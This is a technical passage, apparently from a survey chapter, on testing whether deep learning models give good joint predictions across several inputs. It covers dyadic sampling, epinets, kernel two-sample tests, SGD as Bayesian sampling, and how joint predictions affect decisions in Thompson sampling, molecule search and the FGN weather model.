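In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband and colleagues confirmed that their earlier test stops working as the number of input dimensions grows. They explain the problem with a bag of $M$ coins, each with its own probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A test picks $\tau$ coins at random and tosses each one. A predictor that always answers 50% and treats every toss as independent is exactly right as long as no coin is picked twice. With 1,000 coins and ten tosses, a coin repeats only 4.4% of the time. Osband and colleagues prove that this predictor's loss exceeds the best possible loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $\tau^3/M$, so the test barely penalizes the error when the bag is large.

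Continuous inputs never repeat exactly, but the same thing happens when they are seldom similar. In the logistic regression model described earlier, the log-odds are proportional to $\phi \cdot x$ with random weights $\phi$. The correlation between the log-odds at two inputs is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Two random Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of around ±0.1. Ignoring a correlation of 0.1 lowers a model's log-likelihood by at most 0.005.

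One could predict more labels at once, but the number required soon becomes impractical. With five or more dimensions, the correct distribution's loss was still more than half that of a predictor that always answers 50%, even for 10,000 labels predicted together.

### Repeating two inputs

Their solution, dyadic sampling, guarantees repeated inputs. The test draws two inputs at random, called anchors, and fills a batch of ten by picking one of the two at random each time. A typical batch contains each anchor about five times, with a separate label for each appearance. The loss is calculated as before.

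Repeating a single input would not be enough. Consider a predictor that draws one probability of heads, uniformly between 0 and 1, and uses it for every coin in the bag. It is right about any number of tosses of any one coin, but wrongly treats a toss of one coin as evidence about all the others. The next table gives the average loss on ten tosses, in natural-logarithm units, for three ways of choosing the coins:

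| Predictor | Ten different coins | One coin, ten times | Two coins, five times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.19 |
| Always 50%, independent | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| One shared probability | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.76 |

The correct predictor ties with the one that never learns on the batch with ten different coins, and with the one that confuses all the coins on the batch with one coin. It beats both only on the batch with two coins.

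The logistic regression experiment gave the same pattern. Here, the earlier predictor that uses the same random number at every input corresponds to the shared probability, because its predictions are correct for each input alone but wrong for several inputs together. Batches that repeated one input could not distinguish this predictor from the correct distribution. Above 100 dimensions, random batches of ten could not distinguish the correct distribution from constant 50% predictions. Dyadic batches of ten ranked the correct distribution first in every dimension tested.

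When Osband and colleagues extended the testbed to 100 input dimensions, random batches of ten labels no longer showed a significant difference between the methods, but dyadic batches still showed large differences and ranked the methods in the same order as in two dimensions. Prior functions again helped most when data were scarce, but the amount of data that counted as scarce grew with the dimension.

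Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic that doesn't perfectly replace scoring many inputs at once, because predictions that match on pairs of inputs may not match on larger sets.

A more practical limitation follows from their own argument about high dimensions. The two anchors are also random, so they are usually almost unrelated. Suppose a method for the 100-dimensional logistic problem has the right distribution at each input but draws the values at different inputs independently, like the scatter. It gives the right answer for every repeat of an anchor, and because the anchors' true correlation is only about 0.1, it loses at most about 0.005 on the whole batch. Dyadic sampling would therefore barely penalise this method for failing to generalise from one input to a similar one. Wang and colleagues' score uses batches of strongly correlated inputs, which would reveal this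 failure immediately, but it would miss a spread of the wrong size, which the repeated anchors reveal. Each test largely detects what the other misses, so a method that passes only one may still have a serious fault.

An ensemble can get a poor dyadic score even if its members' outputs vary together correctly across inputs. Half the batch repeats one input, so the ensemble will do badly if its members are too similar at single inputs.

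### Ten real datasets and ImageNet

The same team applied dyadic sampling to ten real datasets. Three were small tables, including the iris flowers and a set of wine ratings, and seven were image collections, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained the methods in the table above on 10, 100, 1,000 or all of the available examples. As in the testbed, no method was significantly better than a single network at predicting one label, but the methods differed greatly at predicting ten labels together. Joint scores in the testbed and on real data had a correlation of 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99. The correlation was also statistically significant on each dataset separately, except iris.

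This partly addresses the concern that prior functions do better only because they match the process that generated the testbed. The ranking also held on photographs, which were not generated by random networks.

Real datasets contain only one label per input, so a batch that repeats an image five times has to repeat its label five times too. Osband and colleagues treat the recorded label as certain, and defend this by noting that a single network is highly accurate on these datasets. But the assumption is wrong for an ambiguous image. If experts would split evenly between two labels, an ensemble whose members all give each label a probability of 0.5 is correct, but it gives five copies of the recorded label a probability of $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$. If half the members are instead certain of one label and half are certain of the other, the probability is 0.5, so this ensemble scores far better.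 When the averaged prediction at an input is fixed, more spread among the members' predictions can only improve the score on copies of one label. A good score on real data is therefore weaker evidence of a correct distribution than a good score in the testbed, where every repeat gets a new label.

The same caution applies to the largest experiment of this kind. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and combined them into ensembles of up to 100. They compared these with an "epinet", a small network that takes a random vector and the internal features of one frozen ResNet, then adds a correction to the ResNet's output. Each random vector gives a different ensemble member. The epinet includes fixed random networks as prior functions.

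Larger ensembles had lower joint losses under dyadic sampling, so differences between the separately trained networks did improve joint predictions here, unlike in the testbed. But one ResNet with an epinet had a much lower joint loss than the ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights than two of those networks. The epinet barely changed the ResNet's scores for predicting a single label. All the epinet's members share one set of trained features, a design that can leave members with the same errors, as it did in the reward models. The result shows that the epinet is better at predicting repeated labels for two images, but it doesn't show whether the epinet's distribution over functions is nearer to a Bayesian posterior than the ensemble's.

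### Comparing whole lists of outputs

The scores so far compare each method with data. A kernel two-sample test compares two methods directly. One picks $n$ inputs and writes each member's outputs there as a vector of $n$ numbers. A kernel then measures how similar two vectors are, for example

$$k(u, v) = e^{-\lVert u - v \rVert^2 / 2h^2}$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for vectors much further apart than the width $h$. If $u, u'$ are independent draws from one method and $v, v'$ from the other, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

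$$\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

It is positive if members resemble others from their own method more than they resemble members of the other method. With this kernel, it is zero only if the two methods have the same joint distribution at the $n$ inputs, so in principle it can detect differences that no pair of inputs reveals. Shuffling the method labels among whole members, as in the comparison of spread, shows whether an observed value could be due to chance.

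Detecting a difference in principle is easier than detecting it with a realistic number of members. Take the earlier example with three signs, in which one distribution makes the third sign the product of the other two and the other makes all three independent. The squared discrepancy works out as

$$\frac{(1 - a)^3}{8}, \qquad a = e^{-2/h^2}$$

For $h = 1$ this is 0.081, for $h = 2$ it is 0.0076, and for $h = 10$ it is about one in a million. A wide kernel is sensitive mainly to differences in means and covariances, and there are none here. A very narrow kernel also works poorly when outputs are continuous, because it treats no two members as similar, whichever method they come from.

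The result is also a single number with no units, which does not show which inputs or relationships differ. The test covers only the chosen inputs, and adding many where the two methods agree can hide a difference at a few others. A handful of ensemble members is too few for this test, as it was for comparing spread.

### Probabilities of whole labelings

A different approach is to train enough networks to count how often each complete set of predictions occurs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* to test whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces functions with the same probabilities as Bayesian inference.

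The main experiment's task was to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Two functions count as the same if they give the same answers on all 100 test images, so there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times from random starts, stopping each run when the network classified every training image correctly. They also drew a million functions from an approximate Bayesian posterior and compared how often each function appeared in the two samples.

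In both distributions, a few tens of lists, a tiny fraction of those possible, held 90% of the probability. The two methods found 913 lists in common, which held 97.70% of the probability under training and 99.96% under the posterior. A list's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. On average the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images and the posterior samples 1.61%. The researchers found similar though often looser agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that training behaves, to a first approximation, like Bayesian sampling, and that this further supports deep ensembles.

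The comparison covers 100 inputs jointly, far more than the other tests, but it records only which class each network chose. Two methods could match on every list of chosen classes and still differ widely in their probabilities. The comparison is also hard to extend, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

Mingard and colleagues also used the posterior of the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks, with the kernel $K$ from the earlier theory, rather than the posterior of the network itself. For training on squared error, they could sample this posterior exactly by treating the labels as numbers with a little Gaussian noise and then rounding the sampled outputs to a class. For cross-entropy, they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, which tends to underestimate the probabilities. They rescaled its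 results to add up to 1, and the agreement was less close than for squared error.

Ten million samples from the neural tangent kernel formula missed many lists that training and the posterior under $K$ found. The lists they did include held 65.8% of the trained networks' probability. This was unexpected because, in theory, the kernel describes what training does to very wide networks, so it should match the trained networks better than the posterior under $K$ does. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumption of infinitely small training steps may explain the mismatch.

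The most important finding about joint behaviour, mentioned only in passing, is that errors on different test images were nearly independent, both in the trained networks and in the posterior samples, although some images were much harder than others. Multiplying the error rates for the separate images therefore accurately predicted how often several would be misclassified together. Suppose three images have error rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rest are always classified correctly. The probability that only the first image is misclassified is then $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, and the same rule gives the probability of every other combination of errors. Any other method with these error rates and independent errors will give each combination the same probability.

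So the close match on whole lists mostly follows from the match at single inputs. It also shows that both methods' predictions are nearly independent across inputs, since a method whose members were all wrong on the same images would not have matched. But it is weak evidence of how well the methods agree on inputs whose function values are strongly related, because random test images, like random inputs in the testbed, rarely include such inputs.

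The agreement also depended on the training settings and the data. With Adam, a variant of SGD, increasing the number of images per training step from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior does not depend on this setting. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, used functions of binary inputs. It also mentions possible evidence that SGD sometimes departs from Bayesian sampling.

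The clearest departure came when Mingard and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the training digits and tested on 50 images. The lists of predictions that both methods found still held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but they accounted for only 24.3% of the trained networks. The other three quarters or so of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The researchers argue that clean data leave a few functions so much more probable than the rest that almost any reasonable procedure will find them. With noisier data, many more functions are plausible, so the details of the procedure have more influence on which ones it finds.

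## When the difference matters for decisions and when it does not

Suppose a port operator must decide today whether to secure the cranes against a possible storm tomorrow. Securing them costs 1 unit, and a storm would do 10 units of damage to unsecured cranes. In one model, every member gives the storm a 20% chance. In another, one member in five gives it a 100% chance and the rest give it 0%. The expected damage to unsecured cranes is 2 units under both models, so the operator should secure them in either case.

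The same holds for any single choice whose payoff $r(a, y)$ depends only on the action $a$ and the outcome $y$ at one input. Averaging the members' expected payoffs gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_y p(y \mid x, w_m)\, r(a,y) = \sum_y \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)\right] r(a,y)$$

and the bracket is the averaged prediction. Two models with the same averaged prediction therefore give every action the same expected payoff and recommend the same action. Matching only the top class would not be enough, since a 5% chance of a storm would not justify securing the cranes.

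If a model's predictions nearly match those of the exact posterior, decisions based on the model are nearly as good. Let $d$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's prediction from the posterior's, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Wen and colleagues proved that acting on the model instead of the posterior lowers expected payoff by at most $\sqrt{2d}$. The total variation between the two predictions is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$, so the model's estimate of each action's expected payoff is off by at most that much. The estimate may be too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one, which doubles the possible loss. For example, a divergence of 0.005 lowers expected payoff by at most 0.1.

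The argument also applies to multiple separate choices whose payoffs add up, because the expected total does not depend on correlations. It fails when payoffs combine in other ways. Suppose an insurer can pay for storm damage at one port but not at two, and each port has a 20% chance of a storm. The chance of ruin is 4% if the storms are independent and 20% if they always occur together. The argument also fails when the outcome of one choice gives the decision-maker useful information for the next.

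### Ten flips of a coin

The fair coin and the one-way coin, which always lands on the same unknown side, have the same averaged prediction for one flip. Suppose a player gets ten flips, may use either coin each time, and earns a point for every head. Using only the fair coin earns 5 points on average, and so does using only the one-way coin, which gives either ten heads or none.

Osband and colleagues describe a better policy, which is to flip the one-way coin first and keep it only if it lands heads. Half the time the player gets 10 heads. The other half, the first flip is wasted and the fair coin gives 4.5 heads on average from the remaining nine. The expected total is

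$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 4.5 = 7.25$$

With $n$ flips, the policy gives $(3n-1)/4$ heads on average and the fair coin gives $n/2$. These averages are equal for a single flip, but over 100 flips the policy averages 74.75 heads and the fair coin averages 50.

A model that predicts 50% for each flip and treats the flips as independent gives no reason to try the one-way coin. The correct joint prediction for two flips does, because it shows that the first flip determines all the later ones. Wen and colleagues extend the example to $K$ actions, all but one of which are fair coins. A program given only the single-flip predictions cannot identify the informative action, so the time it needs to find the best policy grows in proportion to $K$. With the correct joint predictions, it can try that action first.

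### Acting on one member at a time

Working out the best policy in advance is rarely possible with more than a few actions. Thompson sampling is a simple substitute. It draws one member, takes the action that would be best if that member were true, observes the result, updates the model and repeats. In the coin problem, the one-way coin always lands heads in half the members, so each round has a 50% chance of flipping that coin until it is first tried. Over ten flips, this gives an average of 7.0 heads. If all the members gave both coins a 50% chance of heads and never changed, the average would be 5.

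Researchers usually measure such methods by regret, the shortfall compared with someone who knows the best action from the start. That person would average 7.5 heads, so the regret is 0.5 for Thompson sampling and 2.5 for the fair coin alone.

Wen and colleagues proved a bound on regret for a version of Thompson sampling that uses joint predictions. There are $K$ actions, each of which succeeds or fails with its own unknown probability, and the prior may relate these probabilities in any way. In each round, the model generates $\tau$ imaginary outcomes for every action. The method then draws success probabilities from their distribution given those outcomes and takes the action with the highest one. If the model's joint predictions of the imaginary outcomes have an average divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the posterior's in every round, then after $T$ rounds

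$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\log K} + \left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right)T$$

The square root on the left is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the bracket is the extra regret per round from imperfect predictions. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound for exact sampling is 339, or 0.034 per round. Keeping each term in the bracket to 0.05 requires $\tau = 20{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00125$. The theorem shows that good joint predictions are sufficient for low regret, but its conditions are far stricter than any ten-label test can check. Experiments are needed to find out whether results on such a test help predict the quality of decisions.

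Osband and colleagues ran that experiment with 1,000 actions, each a random point in 50 dimensions. A random network from their testbed set each action's probability of a reward. Six methods from the testbed chose actions by Thompson sampling for 50,000 rounds, with 20 random seeds. The stochastic-gradient sampler was too slow to include. Regret correlated strongly with the methods' scores for predicting ten labels together, but not significantly with their scores for predicting one. The scores came from the earlier two-dimensional problems, so the correlation held even though the decision problem was much larger. The pattern was the same with 40 actions in two dimensions and 200 actions in ten.

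The experiment shows that methods with nearly equal single-label scores can make decisions of very different quality. Because the six methods' single-label scores were too close together to predict much, it does not show that single-label accuracy is unimportant when methods differ in it. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of relationships between inputs, because Thompson sampling explores too little whenever ensemble members are too similar at each input, and that similarity also worsens the ten-label score.

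A separate example shows why those relationships matter. Suppose one action has a known payoff of 1, and 99 others share a single unknown payoff, which is a standard normal. A member drawn from the correct joint distribution puts the shared payoff above 1 about 16% of the time, so exact Thompson sampling tries one of the 99 that often, and its expected payoff in the first round is about 0.84. If the method instead draws each action's value independently, from the right distribution for that action, the largest of the 99 draws will almost always exceed 1. The method will then almost always try one of the 99, and its expected payoff in the first round will be about 0. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) uses independent draws because its network outputs only single-input distributions, and describes them as an approximation rather than a draw of one coherent function.

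### Searching with few measurements

Bayesian optimisation searches for the input with the highest value when measurements are limited, using a model of the unknown function to choose where to measure next. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared HMC with deep ensembles on standard test functions and six practical problems. HMC generally found higher values. The ensembles did poorly, and on some problems they stopped improving at values well below those the other methods reached. They did much better when many more measurements were allowed, which fits the testbed's finding that plain ensembles lag most when data are scarce.

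These results concern decisions directly, but they do not show whether the mean or the uncertainty of the predictions was to blame for poor ones. Li and colleagues also built hybrids that took the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. HMC often had a better mean than a standard Gaussian process, but the Gaussian process had better uncertainty estimates. HMC's lead over ensembles could also come partly from its mean. The ranking of methods varied greatly between problems.

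*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025), by contrast, found that HMC and an ensemble performed about equally well on four synthetic functions, with five measurements per round. Its HMC runs kept only 50 samples after 50 warm-up steps, so they may have approximated the posterior poorly. Together, the two studies suggest that an ensemble can be good enough for some searches, but that one has to test it on problems like the intended one.

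### How a model changes with new data

Joint predictions can matter even for a program that predicts only one label at a time. Wen and colleagues consider a stream of labels in which the inputs are independent and the labels are independent given the true function. After each label, the program updates its stored state using only that state and the new example. If its total error from some point onwards is at most $\varepsilon$, its stored state must hold all but at most $\varepsilon$ of the information that the past data contain about the future labels jointly. In the coin example, after one head, the probability of another head is still 50% for the fair coin but 100% for the one-way coin. A program that has stored only "50%" for each coin will update both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong.

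The theorem allows a program to keep all its past data as part of its state. An ensemble that retrains on the full dataset after every label does this, so it may predict the stream well even if its current members make poor joint predictions of several labels. But a program that plans ahead must anticipate how its predictions will change, and retraining may not change them in the way the current members imply.

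*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after an update, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. A model that gives heads 50% now, but would give 90% after a head and 30% after a tail, is incoherent because the average of 90% and 30% is 60%. Exact Bayesian updating is always coherent. Matching current predictions are weak evidence about coherence. In one experiment, two versions of an approximate Gaussian process made identical predictions before an update and differed only in how they updated.

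The researchers then tested whether incoherence changes decisions. On 1,000 problems similar to the testbed's, eight approximate models each chose one of ten batches of inputs to have labelled, once with each of two formulas for the value of a batch. Both formulas subtract the expected entropy after the update, but one starts from the entropy of the current prediction and the other from the entropy of the average updated prediction. The formulas agree for a coherent model, and with exact Bayesian updating they always led to the same choice. With the approximate models, they led to different choices on 26% to 80% of problems, depending on the model, and on 52% for a deep ensemble.

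The formula based on the current prediction did worse on average for all eight models, though it led to the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements. The loss from a disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model had been at single inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the models, compared with only 0.24 for incoherence. Reason and colleagues therefore treat incoherence as a warning that decisions may be distorted, and accuracy as the better guide to how large the loss will be.

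### Choosing several things at once

Correlations between inputs matter most directly when a decision-maker has to choose several inputs together. Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user belongs to one of two equally likely types, and the films have these chances of pleasing each:

| Film | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
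|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

C and D have the highest averages, but whichever type the user is, there is a 13% chance that they will like neither film. Recommending A and B makes it almost certain that the user will like at least one, because each type likes one of the two. Someone who knew only the averages and treated the films as independent would estimate the chance of success at 75% for A and B and 85% for C and D, and would choose the wrong pair.

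The bound $\sqrt{2d}$ still applies if $d$ compares the joint predictions for all four films, but it soon stops being useful as the number of outcomes grows. In the testbed, the plain ensemble's ten-label loss was 0.41 higher than the best sampler's, so its divergence from the posterior was at least about 0.41. That makes the bound at least about 0.9, when the largest possible loss is 1.

Drug discovery poses the same problem on a larger scale, since chemists make and test molecules in batches. Suppose two candidates each have a Gaussian predicted potency with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and only the better one matters. The expected potency of the better one is 5 if the two potencies always rise and fall together, 5.56 if they are independent, and 5.80 if one is high exactly when the other is low. A good batch therefore contains molecules that are unlikely to fail together.

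Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, applied this idea using epinets, small networks that turn each random vector into a different ensemble member. They compared epinets that had different prior functions, including one pretrained on random functions from a modified Gaussian process. On artificial problems, the epinets scored about the same on single predictions but differed clearly on joint ones, and the pretrained version did consistently well.

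They then searched 46,000 molecules for strong inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs block. About 13,000 were known inhibitors, and the rest were computer-generated decoys with simulated potencies. Each method chose 25 molecules per round for 50 rounds. The epinets chose the batch with the highest expected maximum potency, and a single network without uncertainty estimates chose the molecules with the highest predicted potencies. The score below is the average potency of the ten best molecules found, on a logarithmic scale where 1 is the highest potency in the pool.

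| Method | Score | Potency relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 | 1 |
| Single network | 0.869 | 2.8 times |
| Epinet, linear prior | 0.897 | 5.9 times |
| Epinet, random-feature prior | 0.904 | 7.1 times |
| Epinet, pretrained prior | 0.913 | 9.0 times |

The pretrained epinet needed a fifth as many rounds as the single network to find an equally potent molecule. That saving combines the effects of having any uncertainty estimate, a rule for choosing whole batches, and better joint predictions. The differences among the three epinets are better evidence of the effect of joint predictions, since all three used the same rule, but those differences are smaller. The pretrained prior also resembled the process that produced the decoys' potencies, which may have helped the pretrained epinet.

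A second search used 50,000 molecules from the company's library, with measured results. Cutting the joint samples from 5,000 to 10 made the search less efficient. Wang-Henderson and colleagues found that the number of samples needed to estimate a batch's expected maximum grows with the square of the batch size. An ensemble of five or ten networks would supply far too few samples for a batch of 25, even if each network were an exact posterior draw.

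### A weather model trained one location at a time

Joint predictions can be good even when the training loss never compares one location with another. FGN is a global weather model from Google DeepMind, which Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. Its loss scores each weather variable separately at each location. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent forecasts of such a value and $y$ is the value that occurs, the score is

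$$\mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

The score at each location is lowest on average when the forecast distribution there is right. Suppose the temperature in each of two towns differs from its usual value by a standard normal amount. If $z$ is also a standard normal, a model that forecasts a difference of $z$ for both towns gets the same score as one that forecasts $z$ for the first and $-z$ for the second. But the towns' average temperature has a standard deviation of 1 under the first model and 0 under the second.

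The way randomness enters FGN favours realistic joint forecasts. A single vector of 32 random numbers produces all the variation in a forecast of 87 million values. The vector feeds into layers throughout the network that apply the same learned parameters at every location, so forecasts for different places cannot vary independently. In the example of the two towns, a shared formula naturally gives $z$ in both places if their conditions are similar, while giving $z$ in one and $-z$ in the other would require the network to treat them differently. Alet and colleagues suspect that, under this constraint, the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how the weather really varies from place to place. They offer this as an intuition and say it is not guaranteed.

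FGN's joint forecasts scored better than those of GenCast, an earlier model whose training, unlike FGN's, targets the joint distribution. Over regions from 120 to 3,828 kilometres across, FGN's scores were 8.7% better for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maximums. They were also 4.8% better for wind speed, which depends on two separately scored components. FGN's forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead.

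The full system benefits from more than its single-location loss. It combines four separately trained networks, and its last training stage runs up to eight forecast steps in a row, so errors in the joint pattern at one step can worsen scores at later steps. Alet and colleagues therefore tested a single network of GenCast's size, trained on only one step. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of single-location targets and generally did better on the joint tests.

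None of this contradicts the general result. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for each location could minimise the same losses without capturing any relationship between places. FGN's architecture rules out that solution and many others, and the real weather is evidently close to one of the remaining solutions. The designers had to test regional quantities to learn that this constraint suited the problem. It may even be slightly too restrictive, since some humidity forecasts show faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid.

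The recipe also has limits at single locations. In *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) trained FGN and similar models to forecast several days ahead in one step. At three and five days, the models overfitted, and their errors on new data rose while their training errors kept falling. Adding training tasks in which the network also saw a noisy version of the future weather cut FGN's error by 9% at three days but by less than 1% at 12 hours.

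FGN's success depends on a training loss that ordinary deep ensembles lack. The loss compares two forecasts with each other as well as with the outcome, so training corrects a spread that is too narrow or too wide at any location. Members of a deep ensemble train separately, and their losses don't measure how much they differ. FGN can also learn its spread from decades of recorded weather, but there is no record of how widely plausible functions should differ at inputs far from the data.
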